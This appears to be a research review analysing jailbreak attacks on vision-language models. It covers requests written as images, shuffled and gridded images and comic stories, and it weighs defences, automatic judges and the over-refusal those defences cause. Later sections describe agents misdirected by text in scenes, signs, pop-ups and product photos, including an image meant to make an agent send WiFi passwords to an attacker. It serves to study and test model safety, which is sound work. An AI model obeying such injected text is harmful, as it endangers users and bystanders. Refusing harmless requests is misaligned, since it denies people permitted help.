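Suppose a model is given 100 requests written as images, misreads 20, and gives harmful help on 24 of the other 80. Its ordinary attack success rate is 24%, but its rate on the requests it understood is 24/80, or 30%. The 24% describes the model's present risk, while the 30% gives some idea of what might happen if its reading improved but its refusals did not.

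Averaged over all conditions, attack success ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V, an open model. GPT-5 also graded every response, including its own, which could have lowered its measured rate.

### Rotation and blur

The Cisco researchers also rotated, blurred and recoloured the 20-pixel writing:

| Appearance of the writing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
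|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Inverted colours | 5.4% | 17.4% | 74.0% | 43.5% |
| Rotated 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotated 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Heavily blurred | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

The paper describes GPT-4o and Claude as relatively stable under rotation. This is true of GPT-4o, but the success rate on Claude fell from 18.0% to 8.3% at 30 degrees, a relative drop of 54%, compared with 49% for Mistral. Claude's drop was smaller in percentage points only because its rate started lower. In a blog post on the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues correctly say that a 30-degree rotation roughly halves success on Claude, Mistral and Qwen3-VL.

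The study doesn't count refusals and misreadings separately, so it can't show whether the models refused more of the rotated prompts or just couldn't read them.

### What embedding distance predicts

Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for a simple measure that would predict which images succeed. They used embedding models, which, like CLIP, produce vectors for both images and text. If x is the vector for the image and y the vector for the same prompt as text, the distance is

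d = ‖ x/‖x‖ − y/‖y‖ ‖.

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, then

d² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

so a smaller distance means that the vectors point in more similar directions. With an embedding model called JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 for 6-pixel writing to 1.090 for 28-pixel writing, which corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from 0.20 to 0.41.

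Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and attack success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the model under attack. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the distance reliably predicts success. But legibility could produce this correlation without any effect on refusal. When the writing is tiny and hard to read, the embedding model doesn't match the image to its text and the model under attack doesn't understand the request, and larger writing fixes both problems.

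The paper's averages support this explanation. From 12 pixels up, the JinaCLIP distance keeps falling while attack success stays roughly level. Across those nine sizes, the correlation between the two is about +0.4 for GPT-4o and Claude, +0.1 for Mistral and −0.6 for Qwen3-VL. None of these is statistically significant with only nine points, but the strong negative correlation disappears for three of the four models.

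The distance also doesn't predict which kinds of attack GPT-4o refuses. GPTFuzz and GCG prompts had the smallest average distances, but as images they succeeded 0% and 4.9% of the time, respectively. TAP prompts had a larger distance and succeeded 38.4% of the time. The distance seems to reflect whether a model can read the text, harmful or not.

### Restored legibility and reduced refusal

In a follow-up, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tested whether reducing the distance makes attacks more successful. They made small changes to images with degraded writing so that each image's embedding was closer to that of its text. For each failed attack, they recorded whether the model refused, could not read the writing, or failed in some other way.

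The changes sometimes made the text legible but didn't stop the model from refusing. With the smallest writing, GPT-4o at first couldn't read 35 of 50 images and refused 10. After the changes, it couldn't read 10 and refused 28, and only one attack succeeded.

In other cases, refusals fell. With writing rotated 90 degrees, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals dropped from 27 to 19, and 11 attacks succeeded. Cisco considers this pattern more worrying because the changes didn't make the writing any clearer to a person.

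The evidence for reduced refusal is weaker than it looks because Balakrishnan and Mendapara chose 50 prompts whose degraded images had failed on both GPT-4o and Claude. Models don't always give the same response twice, so some of these images might have succeeded on a second attempt without any change. The paper doesn't report a repeat test of the original images to show how many would have.

### Refusal follows readable writing

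Li and colleagues found many neurons that drive refusal of harmful text but few that drive refusal of harmful pictures. They also compared writing and pictures directly, testing the same ten models on 472 harmful requests. For each request, they used three typed questions: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral question about the activity shown in the image. They asked each question under eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and the request written in plain type, in handwriting or as a poster.

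The table gives refusal rates for six of the models, using plain type for the written requests:

| Model | Typed request, no image | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, written request | Harmless question, harmful picture | Harmless question, written request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% | 18.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 88.7% | 97.6% | 24.8% | 54.5% |
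| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 93.4% | 100.0% | 17.5% | 10.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 55.4% | 87.1% | 8.4% | 18.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% | 17.4% | 32.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 10.4% | 61.7% | 3.5% | 11.7% |

With the neutral question, all ten models refused written requests more often than harmful pictures. A sentence usually makes a request clearer than a photograph does, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean the models overlook harm in pictures.

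The models also refused requests written as images almost as often as typed ones. Averaged over the ten models, the refusal rate was 92.6% for typed requests and 87.5% for requests written as images with the neutral question. The true difference may be smaller, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models had refused as typed text. This selection raises the typed rate more directly than the image rate.

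Harmful writing in an image also caused over-refusal. Qwen3-VL-32B refused 1.1% of harmless questions asked without an image, but 54.5% when the image contained an unrelated harmful request that the user hadn't asked it to answer. The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B were exceptions to the general pattern and refused slightly more often with harmful pictures than with harmful writing.

Suppressing the neurons that Li and colleagues had found using text also lowered refusal of harmful pictures paired with the neutral question by an average of 20 points. Suppressing the few neurons found using pictures changed refusal of these pictures by −6.9 to +24.0 points. Refusal of pictures therefore seems to depend partly on the same neurons as refusal of text.

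### Possible explanations

A request written as an image may escape refusal in some products because the service filters only typed text. That can't explain *FigStep*'s results on open models, which ran without such a filter. It doesn't explain the Cisco results either, since the researchers turned off the guardrails around the closed models.

Filtering the text extracted from an image can still miss harmful requests. When Gong and colleagues ran a text-recognition tool on their images, it detected the text 89% of the time. But Llama 2, used as a classifier, flagged only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30%.

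A better explanation for the early results is that models had learned to refuse mainly from text. Gong and colleagues plotted the internal vectors of harmful and harmless questions in LLaVA and MiniGPT4. The harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when presented as FigStep prompts. The overlap may partly reflect the wording that all FigStep prompts share.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) found that a newer model, Qwen3-VL-32B, also responds differently to harmful text and harmful images. Its internal refusal signal was strongest for harmful typed text and moderate for harmful images.

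*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* suggests that a model may have information about whether an image is unsafe without using it well. In Gemma 3 4B, safe and unsafe images both shifted the model's activations towards refusal, which hid the difference between them. Subtracting the average activation for randomly coloured images made the two groups easier to tell apart.

Evidence from attention is harder to interpret. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention given to text tokens, while harmful parts of pictures received 2.98% of the attention given to image tokens. But an image usually has many more tokens than a short question, so each part of it tends to get a smaller share. The study also compared text that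 models reliably refused with pictures they had failed to refuse, which would exaggerate any difference.

If models learn to refuse mainly from text, reading a request written as an image could reactivate refusal. This would explain why the models Li and colleagues tested refused writing more often than pictures, and why GPT-4o refused more once it could read the smallest writing. If newer models connect what they read more closely to what they learned from text, it would also explain why requests written as images had a large advantage on some 2023 models but not consistently on newer ones. The suppression results don't test this directly, because they don't report written requests with the neutral question separately.

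Reactivation alone would at most make models refuse pictured requests as often as typed ones, so it can't explain why GPT-4o and Claude complied less with pictured prompts in the Cisco study. Developers may have trained these models specifically to be less likely to follow instructions in images, or the jailbreak wording may be less effective when the model has to read it from an image. Testing the same models on plain harmful requests, which have no jailbreak wording to weaken, would help separate these two possibilities.

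## Whether shuffled images, grids and comics weaken refusal

Researchers have got models to answer harmful requests by shuffling parts of an image, spreading the request over a grid of panels or turning it into a comic. Most of these attacks also reword the request, split it into milder questions or ask the model to continue a story. In the tests that separate these changes from the arrangement of the image, arrangement alone usually had a small effect.

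### Shuffled blocks

In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025) took requests about illegal activities from MM-SafetyBench, cut each picture into four blocks and randomly shuffled the blocks. ChatGPT-3.5 scored the responses from 1, for a safe answer, to 5, for one that fully did what the attacker wanted. The average score rose by 1.21 for LLaVA-NEXT, 0.84 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for InternVL-2. Shuffling the words of the typed text instead of the picture raised LLaVA-NEXT's score from 2.48 to 3.32 and InternVL-2's from 1.65 to 3.38.

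The researchers argue that this happens because a model can still understand a scrambled request, but its refusal training doesn't work on requests in that form. They also plotted InternVL-2's internal activations for original and shuffled requests, which overlapped in the early layers and separated in the later ones. This fits their explanation and many others, since a model's later activations should differ whenever it is about to refuse one request and answer another.

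The reported rises probably overstate the effect of shuffling. Zhao and colleagues shuffled each input three times and reported the highest score, but the original input had only one version. Suppose a model's answer scores 5 on 20% of tries and 1 on the rest, whatever the order of the blocks. Its average score on a single try is 1.8. If three tries are independent, at least one scores 5 in 48.8% of cases, so the average highest score is about 2.95, which is 1.15 higher even though shuffling had no effect.

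A later test on GPT-4o included a single random shuffle, which makes for a fairer comparison:

| Input to GPT-4o | Tries counted | Average score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One | 1.64 | 13.40% |
| Image and text shuffled | One | 2.65 | 28.87% |
| Only image shuffled | Best of several | 2.51 | 35.05% |
| Only text shuffled | Best of several | 3.69 | 67.01% |
| Image and text shuffled | Best of several | 3.96 | 80.41% |

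Shuffling both the image and the text once roughly doubled the success rate, so shuffling seems to have a real effect, but most of the rise to 80.41% came from repeated attempts. Shuffling the text also contributed more than shuffling the image. Zhao and colleagues don't report the success rate for a single shuffle of the image alone, which would show the effect of rearranging it. The 35.05% success rate for images isn't strong evidence of that effect, because three independent tries at the original 13.40% rate would succeed at least once 35% of the time.

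Cutting the picture into more blocks removed the benefit of shuffling it. With the text shuffled as well, the attack's success rate fell from 80.41% with four blocks to 68.04% with 16, about the same as with the picture left whole. This supports the idea that the attack works only if the model can understand the picture. But turning the picture grey, blurring it, flipping it or covering parts of it also raised the harmfulness scores, though by less than shuffling did. Turning a picture grey doesn't move any of its parts, so some of the effect may come from any unfamiliar change to the image.

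The scores are also doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused a request about spreading malware but responded to the shuffled version by describing the picture, a dark room full of screens. It seems to have misread the shuffled words as a request for a description. The response lists what the screens and shadowy figures suggest and contains no usable method, yet the judge counted it as harmful help and gave it a 5.

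### Split requests in grids

A distraction grid spreads a harmful request over several panels as a set of milder questions and surrounds them with irrelevant panels. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking*, propose that a complex image increases the amount of information a model has to process, and that this overload weakens its defences. They tested the parts of the attack separately on GPT-4o:

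| Image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole request | 3.20% |
| Split request, no other panels | 18.80% |
| Split request with panels of random noise | 20.00% |
| Split request with copies of one photograph | 24.66% |
| Split request with varied photographs | 43.73% |

The last three images have the same number of panels in the same arrangement, and noise panels take up as many visual tokens as photographs of the same size. But noise panels added only 1.2 percentage points to the success rate, so the number of panels and the amount of input can't explain the attack by themselves. The content of the irrelevant panels made a much larger difference, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the pictures' complexity matters and their content doesn't.

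The typed instruction mattered too. With the image design unchanged, different wording moved the success rate from 32.00% to 43.73%.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, replaced the photographs with irrelevant written questions and tested the arrangement directly. They used four grid shapes and four placements of the harmful panels, on three sizes of Qwen3-VL:

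| Model | Request left whole | Request split | Split request, four grid shapes | Split request, four placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 12.1% | 48.1% | 44.7–49.5% | 35.5–48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.1% | 52.7% | 52.0–52.9% | 35.7–53.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 22.1% | 57.6% | 55.7–57.6% | 54.1–57.6% |

Splitting the request raised attack success by 35 to 44 points, while changing the grid's shape moved it by at most 5. Placement changed it by up to 17 points on the two smaller models but had little effect on the largest. So layout does affect some models, mainly through the order of the panels.

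Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their shape test is limited because the typed instruction told the model which panels to deal with. An attack that left the model to work out the arrangement might depend more on the grid's shape, though it would probably also fail more often.

Distraction made little difference to the attack's success on the largest model, although Chen and colleagues write that the attack is ineffective without irrelevant questions. Removing all the irrelevant panels lowered success only from 57.60% to 56.53% on the 30B model, compared with drops from 52.67% to 27.20% on the 8B model and from 48.13% to 30.53% on the 4B model.

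On all three models, the attack succeeded more often when the questions were written in an image. When the researchers typed the same split questions and irrelevant questions instead, the success rate fell to 20.13% on the smallest model, 11.60% on the middle one and 20.27% on the largest. In the Cisco study, by contrast, Qwen3-VL-4B complied with whole prompts about as often in either form. The typed version here also came with a blank image and put the harmful questions last, so the switch to typed text may not explain the whole drop. If the result holds, models are more likely to comply with a split request when it is written in an image, even though the grid's shape hardly matters.

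These results suggest that the main weakness is decomposition, in which a request is split into questions that each look fairly harmless and the model fails to judge what the answers add up to. Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's Moderation API, an external filter, on the grids, and it flagged none of them. Attackers also split requests in ordinary typed conversations, so a model that treated every layout the same way could still answer a split request.

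### A story drawn in several pictures

A comic also divides a request, but its panels are connected. *Sequential Comics for Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Structured Visual Storytelling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn each harmful request into a short story and an image generator to draw it. The researchers then asked eleven models to explain what the story showed. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score to at least one of five responses.

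By that measure, the comics succeeded on an average of 83.39% of MM-SafetyBench requests. The rate was 47.25% for GPT-5, 83.23% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 83.76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On another dataset, HADES, the rate was 22.53% for GPT-5, 87.60% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 84.00% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of presenting the pictures, apparently on GPT-4o, judging by the scores. With the same simple instruction, a single picture of the request succeeded 13.14% of the time. A comic with all its panels joined into one image succeeded 58.57% of the time, and the same panels sent as separate images succeeded 59.79% of the time. Joining the panels made no measurable difference, because the paper elsewhere reports 62.89% for separate images, and that discrepancy is larger than the gap between the two formats.

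The comic did far better than the single picture, but it also contained more information. The language model that wrote the story had already laid out its stages, so the target model had less to infer. More elaborate instructions with the same pictures raised the success rate to 78.65%.

### ComicJailbreak

*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) uses simpler comics that make comparisons easier. Its benchmark, ComicJailbreak, starts from 200 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similarly sensitive topics. Each comic has three panels. The first two introduce a character and a situation without revealing the request, and the third contains a short version of it. The model must then continue the story by writing what the character produces.

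The comics come in five types, in which the character writes an article, code or a social media message, learns from an instructional guide, or gives a speech. The researchers reworded each request to fit the types that suited it. The resulting 1,167 comics include an article and a message for all 300 requests, a speech for 241, an instructional guide for 239 and code for 87. Because the harmful and harmless requests use the same drawings, the benchmark can measure attack success and over-refusal in the same layout.

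Tan and colleagues tested 20 models, six closed and 14 open. They compared the comics with plain typed requests, a known typed jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, and the original request written over each of three unrelated pictures. Three automatic judges graded the responses, and an attack succeeded if at least two called the response harmful. These are the success rates for seven of the models:

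| Model | Typed request | Typed jailbreak | Text over unrelated pictures | Best comic type | At least one comic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8.5% | 6.0% | 3.0–5.0% | 12.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 7.5% | 2.0–2.5% | 19.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.5% | 12.5% | 2.0–3.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 61.5% | 3.5–4.0% | 78.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 29.0% | 21.0% | 8.0–10.5% | 78.5% | 90.5% |
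| Llama 4 Scout | 14.0% | 90.5% | 10.0–13.5% | 51.0% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 3.5% | 74.5% | 3.0–4.5% | 77.5% | 91.5% |

None of these is a current flagship, so the rates describe models from late 2025 and earlier.

Writing a request over an unrelated picture rarely worked, and on most of these models it worked less often than typing the request. This agrees with the tests on single images of text, in which newer models didn't consistently comply more when the request was shown as an image. The comics worked much better than requests written over pictures on every model in the table, so something about the comics, or the instructions that came with them, weakened refusal.

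The new wording may explain part of this. One harmful request asked the model to encourage a person to gamble away their life savings, while the comic version asked for a speech about the benefits of doing so. GPT-5 mini refused the request in the other forms but answered the comic, listing the speaker's reasons and adding a reality check. Some people would consider writing a speech for a character less harmful than persuading a particular person.

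The code column in the full results is misleading. The published rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that Tan and colleagues divided the number of successes by all 200 harmful requests, including those with no comic of that type. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 26.0% for code would then mean 52 successes. There are at most 87 code comics with harmful requests, so at least about 60% of them would have worked. The low rates for code may largely reflect missing comics, although the paper describes code as the easiest type to defend against.

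### What the pictures add

The comics combine drawings, a story, a role for the model and a gap for it to fill. To separate the drawings from the rest, Tan and colleagues described the panels in words and gave three open models the same stories as text. They also tried the reworded requests with no story. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded in at least one of the five types:

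| Model | Reworded request only | Story as text | Story as comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0% | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 39.0% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |

The story accounts for most of the increase on Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL, and on Gemma the text version was slightly more effective at weakening refusal than the comic. On Llama, the drawings added another 20 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute the weaker refusals to the visual channel alone.

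Drawings can substantially change the success rate for particular requests, even when the combined score, which counts any success, barely changes. For Qwen2.5-VL, the combined scores were 87.5% for the text stories and 90.0% for the comics, but averaged over the five types, the text stories succeeded 38.2% of the time and the comics 48.0%. The comics did much better for messages and speeches, while the text did better for instructional guides. For Llama, success with messages rose from 20.0% as text to 68.0% as a comic.

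The number of panels mattered less. When Tan and colleagues removed either the first or the second panel, the combined success rate changed by at most 6 percentage points on each of the three models, so the attack evidently doesn't need three panels. On Gemma, the rate rose from 89.0% to 93.5% without the first panel and to 95.0% without the second. However, removing either panel made Llama refuse more harmless requests. It refused at least one comic for 13% of these requests with three panels, 24% without the first panel and 39% without the second.

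The study didn't reorder the panels, move the request within the picture or show the comic without asking the model to complete the story. It therefore provides more evidence about storytelling than about layout. The strongest evidence about layout is that the attack still worked with a panel removed and, on two of three models, with no pictures.

### Counting the best of several tries

The highest figures in these studies count a request as successful if any of several versions succeeds. Suppose that five versions succeed with probabilities p₁ to p₅. If the results are independent, the probability of at least one success is

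1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

For GPT-5.1, the five types of comic succeeded for 15.0%, 2.5%, 26.0%, 3.5% and 16.0% of harmful requests. Independence would give

1 − 0.85 × 0.975 × 0.74 × 0.965 × 0.84 = 50.3%.

The measured combined rate was 39.0%. It would have been 26.0%, the rate of the best single type, if the successes had overlapped completely, and 63.0% if no request had succeeded in more than one type. Some requests evidently did succeed in more than one type, which would be expected if GPT-5.1 is generally less strict about certain topics. The 50.3% is only a rough comparison, because some requests had no comic in one or more of the five types and so could not succeed there.

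The combined rate reflects a real risk, because an attacker can try several comics and needs only one to work. But it isn't comparable with the 6.5% for a single typed request. Even with no overlap, the three rates for the pictures with text over them would add up to only 7.5%, so the comics' advantage over those pictures is much larger than the scoring can explain.

Repeating the same kind of attack also raises its success rate. Chen and colleagues repeated their whole procedure five times and counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked. The rate rose from 48.13% to 74.67% on Qwen3-VL-4B and from 52.67% to 82.13% on Qwen3-VL-8B. Yang and colleagues also counted any success over several runs, which raised the average for four closed models from 52.40% to 74.10%. The grid kept the same shape in these runs, although its contents could vary.

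A best-of-five score is hard to read as evidence that layout matters. If five layouts together succeed on 75% of requests and one layout succeeds on 50% in a single try, five tries with that one layout might also reach 75%. Measuring the effect of changing the layout requires comparing five layouts with five repeats of one layout, and none of these studies reports that comparison.

### Defences and harmless comics

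Tan and colleagues also counted refusals of the harmless requests. Without any added defence, Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused 18% of these requests when they were typed and 14% to 17% when they were written over an unrelated picture. When they were presented as comics, it refused at least one comic for only 3% of the requests. The comics thus lowered refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, which suggests that they made the model less inclined to refuse in general and didn't only hide harmful content.

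The method for counting refusals may exaggerate this. It looks for phrases such as "I cannot" in the first sentence of a response. A model that starts by continuing the story and refuses afterwards would count as having answered.

The researchers then tested three defences that don't require retraining. AdaShield adds an instruction to check the image and text step by step and refuse if they are harmful. Attack as Defense (AsD) adds a safety instruction and slightly alters the image to make the model more cautious. In self-reflection, the model judges whether its own answer was harmful and rewrites it if necessary.

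The defenses AdaShield and AsD lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded in at least one comic by more than 80% on both versions of Qwen3-VL 235B. They were less effective on the Gemini models, particularly Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

But the defences also made several models refuse most of the harmless comics. The share of harmless requests refused in at least one comic rose by more than 80 percentage points on Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL 235B. Without the defences, Gemma and Qwen3-VL Instruct had refused none of these requests. Some smaller models refused even when the request was for advice on how to introduce yourself. A defence that rejects nearly every comic can achieve a low attack success rate without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

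Self-reflection was gentler, and its effects varied from model to model:

| Model | Harmful requests with at least one success | Harmless requests with at least one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.0% → 13.5% | 0% → 54.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 86.0% → 54.0% | 13.0% → 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.0% → 68.0% | 6.0% → 6.0% |

Tan and colleagues say self-reflection has little effect on over-refusal. This is true of Qwen2.5-VL, but with it Gemma went from refusing none of the harmless requests to refusing at least one comic for more than half of them.

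The defences' effects also varied with the type of comic. Article comics still had the highest attack success rates against AdaShield and AsD, while message comics led to the most refusals of harmless requests. Both types use the same three-panel layout, so this difference probably comes from the story and the kind of writing requested.

Zhang and colleagues tested two filters, Llama Guard and LLaVA Guard, against their sequential comics on GPT-4o, and both gave only modest protection. Llama Guard lowered attack success from 81.32% to 78.37%, and LLaVA Guard lowered it to 66.98%. They don't report how many harmless comics the filters would have blocked.

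### How reliable the judges are

All of these success rates depend on automatic judges. Tan and colleagues checked theirs by having people label 2,869 responses. Two people labelled each response, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.751. (Kappa is 0 if people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree.)

The majority vote of the three judges was reasonably accurate on harmful requests. It wrongly flagged 10.0% of the responses that people considered harmless and missed 18.3% of those they considered harmful. It was less accurate on harmless requests, where it wrongly flagged 23.4% of the harmless responses and missed 42.2% of the harmful ones.

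The errors on harmless requests matter more than those percentages suggest, because few of the responses were harmful. People labelled 45 of 1,435 responses as harmful, while the judges flagged 352. The judges missed 42.2% of the 45, so only 26 of their flags were correct and about 93% were wrong. Many of the false alarms came from sensitive words in innocent answers. One harmful response the judges missed was a cheerful post encouraging people to join the Tide Pod Challenge, in which people bite into laundry detergent capsules.

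The three judges made different kinds of mistakes. On harmless requests, HarmBench wrongly flagged 43.7% of the harmless responses. BeaverDam-7B wrongly flagged 8.9% but missed 51.1% of the harmful ones. Both studies of distraction grids used BeaverDam-7B as their only judge. Studies that use different judges can therefore report different success rates for the same responses.

Counting a request as a success if any of five tries succeeds makes false alarms more serious. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of safe responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of five safe responses in 41% of cases (1 − 0.9⁵), slightly more than the 39.0% measured for GPT-5.1. The judges' error rate on that model's responses must have been much lower than 10%, since they flagged only 3.5% of them in total. But even a judge with a 2% error rate would wrongly flag about 10% of requests after five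 tries, enough to make a fairly safe model look noticeably worse.

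## How text placed in scenes and on screens misdirects agents

An agent is a model that acts for a user, for example by clicking on web pages, running commands or steering a drone. It takes in new images as it works, and many of them contain text written by strangers. A seller can add words to a product photograph, an advertiser can buy space for a pop-up, and anyone can hold up a sign. None of these people needs access to the user's conversation with the agent.

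### From seen to obeyed

At each step, the agent receives a screenshot or camera frame, and the model reads any text in it along with the user's request and the developer's instructions. That text acts as a command only if it determines the model's next action, such as a click or an order to move forward. The surrounding software then carries out the action regardless of what prompted it.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) recorded the reasons GPT-4o gave while controlling a small robot car with another vehicle in its way. GPT-4o read a sign on the vehicle with an instruction to proceed, and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It still chose to move forward because the sign suggested that this was safe.

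*AgentTypo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) attacks web agents in which the model also captions each picture on the page. If the caption repeats words from the picture, the agent receives them twice, once in the picture and once as ordinary text.

A user can also unintentionally ask an agent to follow an attacker's instructions in an image. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the user asks the agent to look at an image on the desktop, summarise the action items and handle anything that needs doing. The image contains text intended to make the agent send the computer's saved WiFi passwords to an attacker. The agent can't simply ignore the text, because the user has asked it to act on what the image contains.

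An agent's written reasoning doesn't always show that a pop-up has misdirected it. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, read the reasoning from 50 successful attacks on each of two kinds of agent. In about 90% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the target that the pop-up had told the agent to click. But in some cases the reasoning described the correct next step and the agent clicked on the pop-up anyway. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss these attacks.

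### Text that fits the scene

The wrong labels in *SCAM* had nothing to do with the scene. Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *SceneTAP*, instead had GPT-4o write text that suggested a plausible wrong answer to a particular question. GPT-4o also chose a suitable surface, such as a wall or a T-shirt, and an image generator drew the text there. The table shows how often GPT-4o, as the model under attack, gave a wrong answer:

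| Type of question | No added text | Text in the centre | Text fitted to the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 0.2% | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| Visual attributes | 3.1% | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| Counting | 2.4% | 6.8% | 15.3% |
| Common sense | 6.6% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| General open questions | 35.6% | 39.8% | 52.4% |
| Driving | 47.1% | 50.9% | 73.4% |

The paper calls all of these figures attack success rates, but GPT-4o was counted as failing on 47.1% of the driving questions with no added text. The fitted text therefore accounts for about 26 points of the 73.4%.

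In tests on LLaVA, moving the text from the centre to a relevant part of the scene made it more effective, and then choosing a more natural place slightly reduced that gain. The researchers also mapped the effect of position in two photographs, which are too few to establish a general rule, and found that text worked best near the object in question. The text fitted to the scene wasn't especially well hidden, since ChatGPT rated its naturalness at only 4.7 to 6.1 out of 10 on average.

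Cao and colleagues also printed text for four real scenes and photographed the result. The printed text still misled models, but four selected examples don't give a success rate.

### Printed signs and robots

Burbano and colleagues measured success with printed signs as well as digital ones. In their digital tests, a drone had to choose a safe roof to land on, another drone had to find a police car, and a driving system had to decide what to do at a junction or crossing. The researchers tuned each sign on one set of images and tested it on others. For the printed tests, they photographed signs with the robot car's own camera. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, without and with the sign:

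| Test | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, digital sign | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Finding a police car, digital sign | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Driving, digital sign | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign to the side | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

Most of the effect evidently survives printing and photography. It is unclear exactly how much is lost, because the robot car was tested in a different setting from the digital driving test. The researchers varied the lighting and the positions of the sign and the vehicle ahead, but the averages don't show at what distance or angle a sign stops working. In a flight simulator, a sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs despite changes in height and viewing angle, but that sign was digital.

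The wording usually mattered more than the colours. On the landing task, signs with tuned colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time on GPT-4o. Well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and tuning both raised the rate to 72.8%. On the police-car task, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 86.5% of the time. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also misled the driving system in the examples shown, so passers-by may not be able to read a sign that misleads the system.

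A sign can cause harm even if the robot eventually makes the right decision. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, used signs that set the model a reasoning problem in conflict with its driving task. The model then spent longer reasoning before it chose an action. Across 3,000 road scenes, four such texts had these average effects:

| Model | Digital text | Printed text |
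|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 1.15–2.24 times slower | 4.74 times slower |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 1.81–3.11 times slower | 2.06 times slower |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.25–6.96 times slower | 2.03 times slower |

Random text made almost no difference, so the delay doesn't come merely from having more text to process. The delay also depends heavily on the scene. On a subset of 100 images, one of the four texts slowed Gemma 3 by a factor of 16.75, more than twice the highest average on the full set.

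The printed test used a single sign about 1.9 metres from the camera in an office. Kimi-VL slowed down more there than in the digital road scenes, probably because the setting was different and not because printed signs work better. The test shows that the effect can persist when a real camera captures the sign, but not how it changes with distance or angle.

### Product photographs and pop-ups

An attacker can often change only part of a web page. Li and colleagues assumed, for instance, that a seller could change the pictures and descriptions of their own products. They tested 77 tasks on classified-advert, shopping and discussion sites. The attacker tried to make the agent report a false detail, such as a wrong email address, or take an unwanted action, such as adding an item to the basket.

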